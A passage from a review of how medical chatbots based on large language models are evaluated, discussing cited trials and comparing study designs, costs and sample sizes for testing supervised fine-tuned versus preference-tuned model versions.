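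PreA did better than a version of the same model further fine-tuned on local dialogues, which fits the doubts about using doctors' everyday conversations as training text. But no randomised group used the fine-tuned version, so the trial does not show how it would have affected patients' care.

In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis to a chatbot or traditional education. This design can show whether the chatbot as a whole benefits patients, but not which stage of training produced any benefit.

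### Comparing two versions of one model

Any of these designs could test preference tuning if researchers ran the SFT and preference-tuned versions under the same conditions. The designs would measure different things, and their costs would differ greatly.

| Design | What it could show about preference tuning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Whether the tuned version asks better questions and makes more correct diagnoses on the same cases | Preparing cases and having clinicians score transcripts |
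| Replayed hospital records | Whether it requests useful tests and reaches the recorded diagnosis | Obtaining, anonymising and checking records |
| Members of the public with invented symptoms | Whether people make better decisions after using it | Hundreds of participants for each version |
| Supervised use in a clinic | Whether problems appear with real patients | A physician's time for every conversation |
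| Randomised trial in routine care | Whether it improves care or health | Large numbers of patients and months of clinical work |

Few researchers have made this comparison with real people, probably for several reasons. Developers usually treat the SFT version as unfinished, and clinics have little reason to offer patients a version its developers expect to be worse. Most trials test whether a chatbot improves on usual care, and adding a group for the SFT version would leave fewer patients in each of the other groups. The models can also be out of date by the time results are published. Bean and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026.

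The difference between two versions may also be too small to detect without many responses. Suppose 43% of people choose the right level of care with the SFT version, about the same as in Bean and colleagues' experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%, researchers would need about 390 responses for each version. To detect a rise to 48%, they would need about 1,550 for each.

An experiment with invented symptoms could still be affordable. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for up to two scenarios. At that rate, paying enough participants to detect a ten-point difference would cost about £900, although doctors would also have to write the scenarios and agree on the answers. The experiment would put no patient's care at risk, so researchers could test the SFT version without offering clinic patients a model they expected to be worse.
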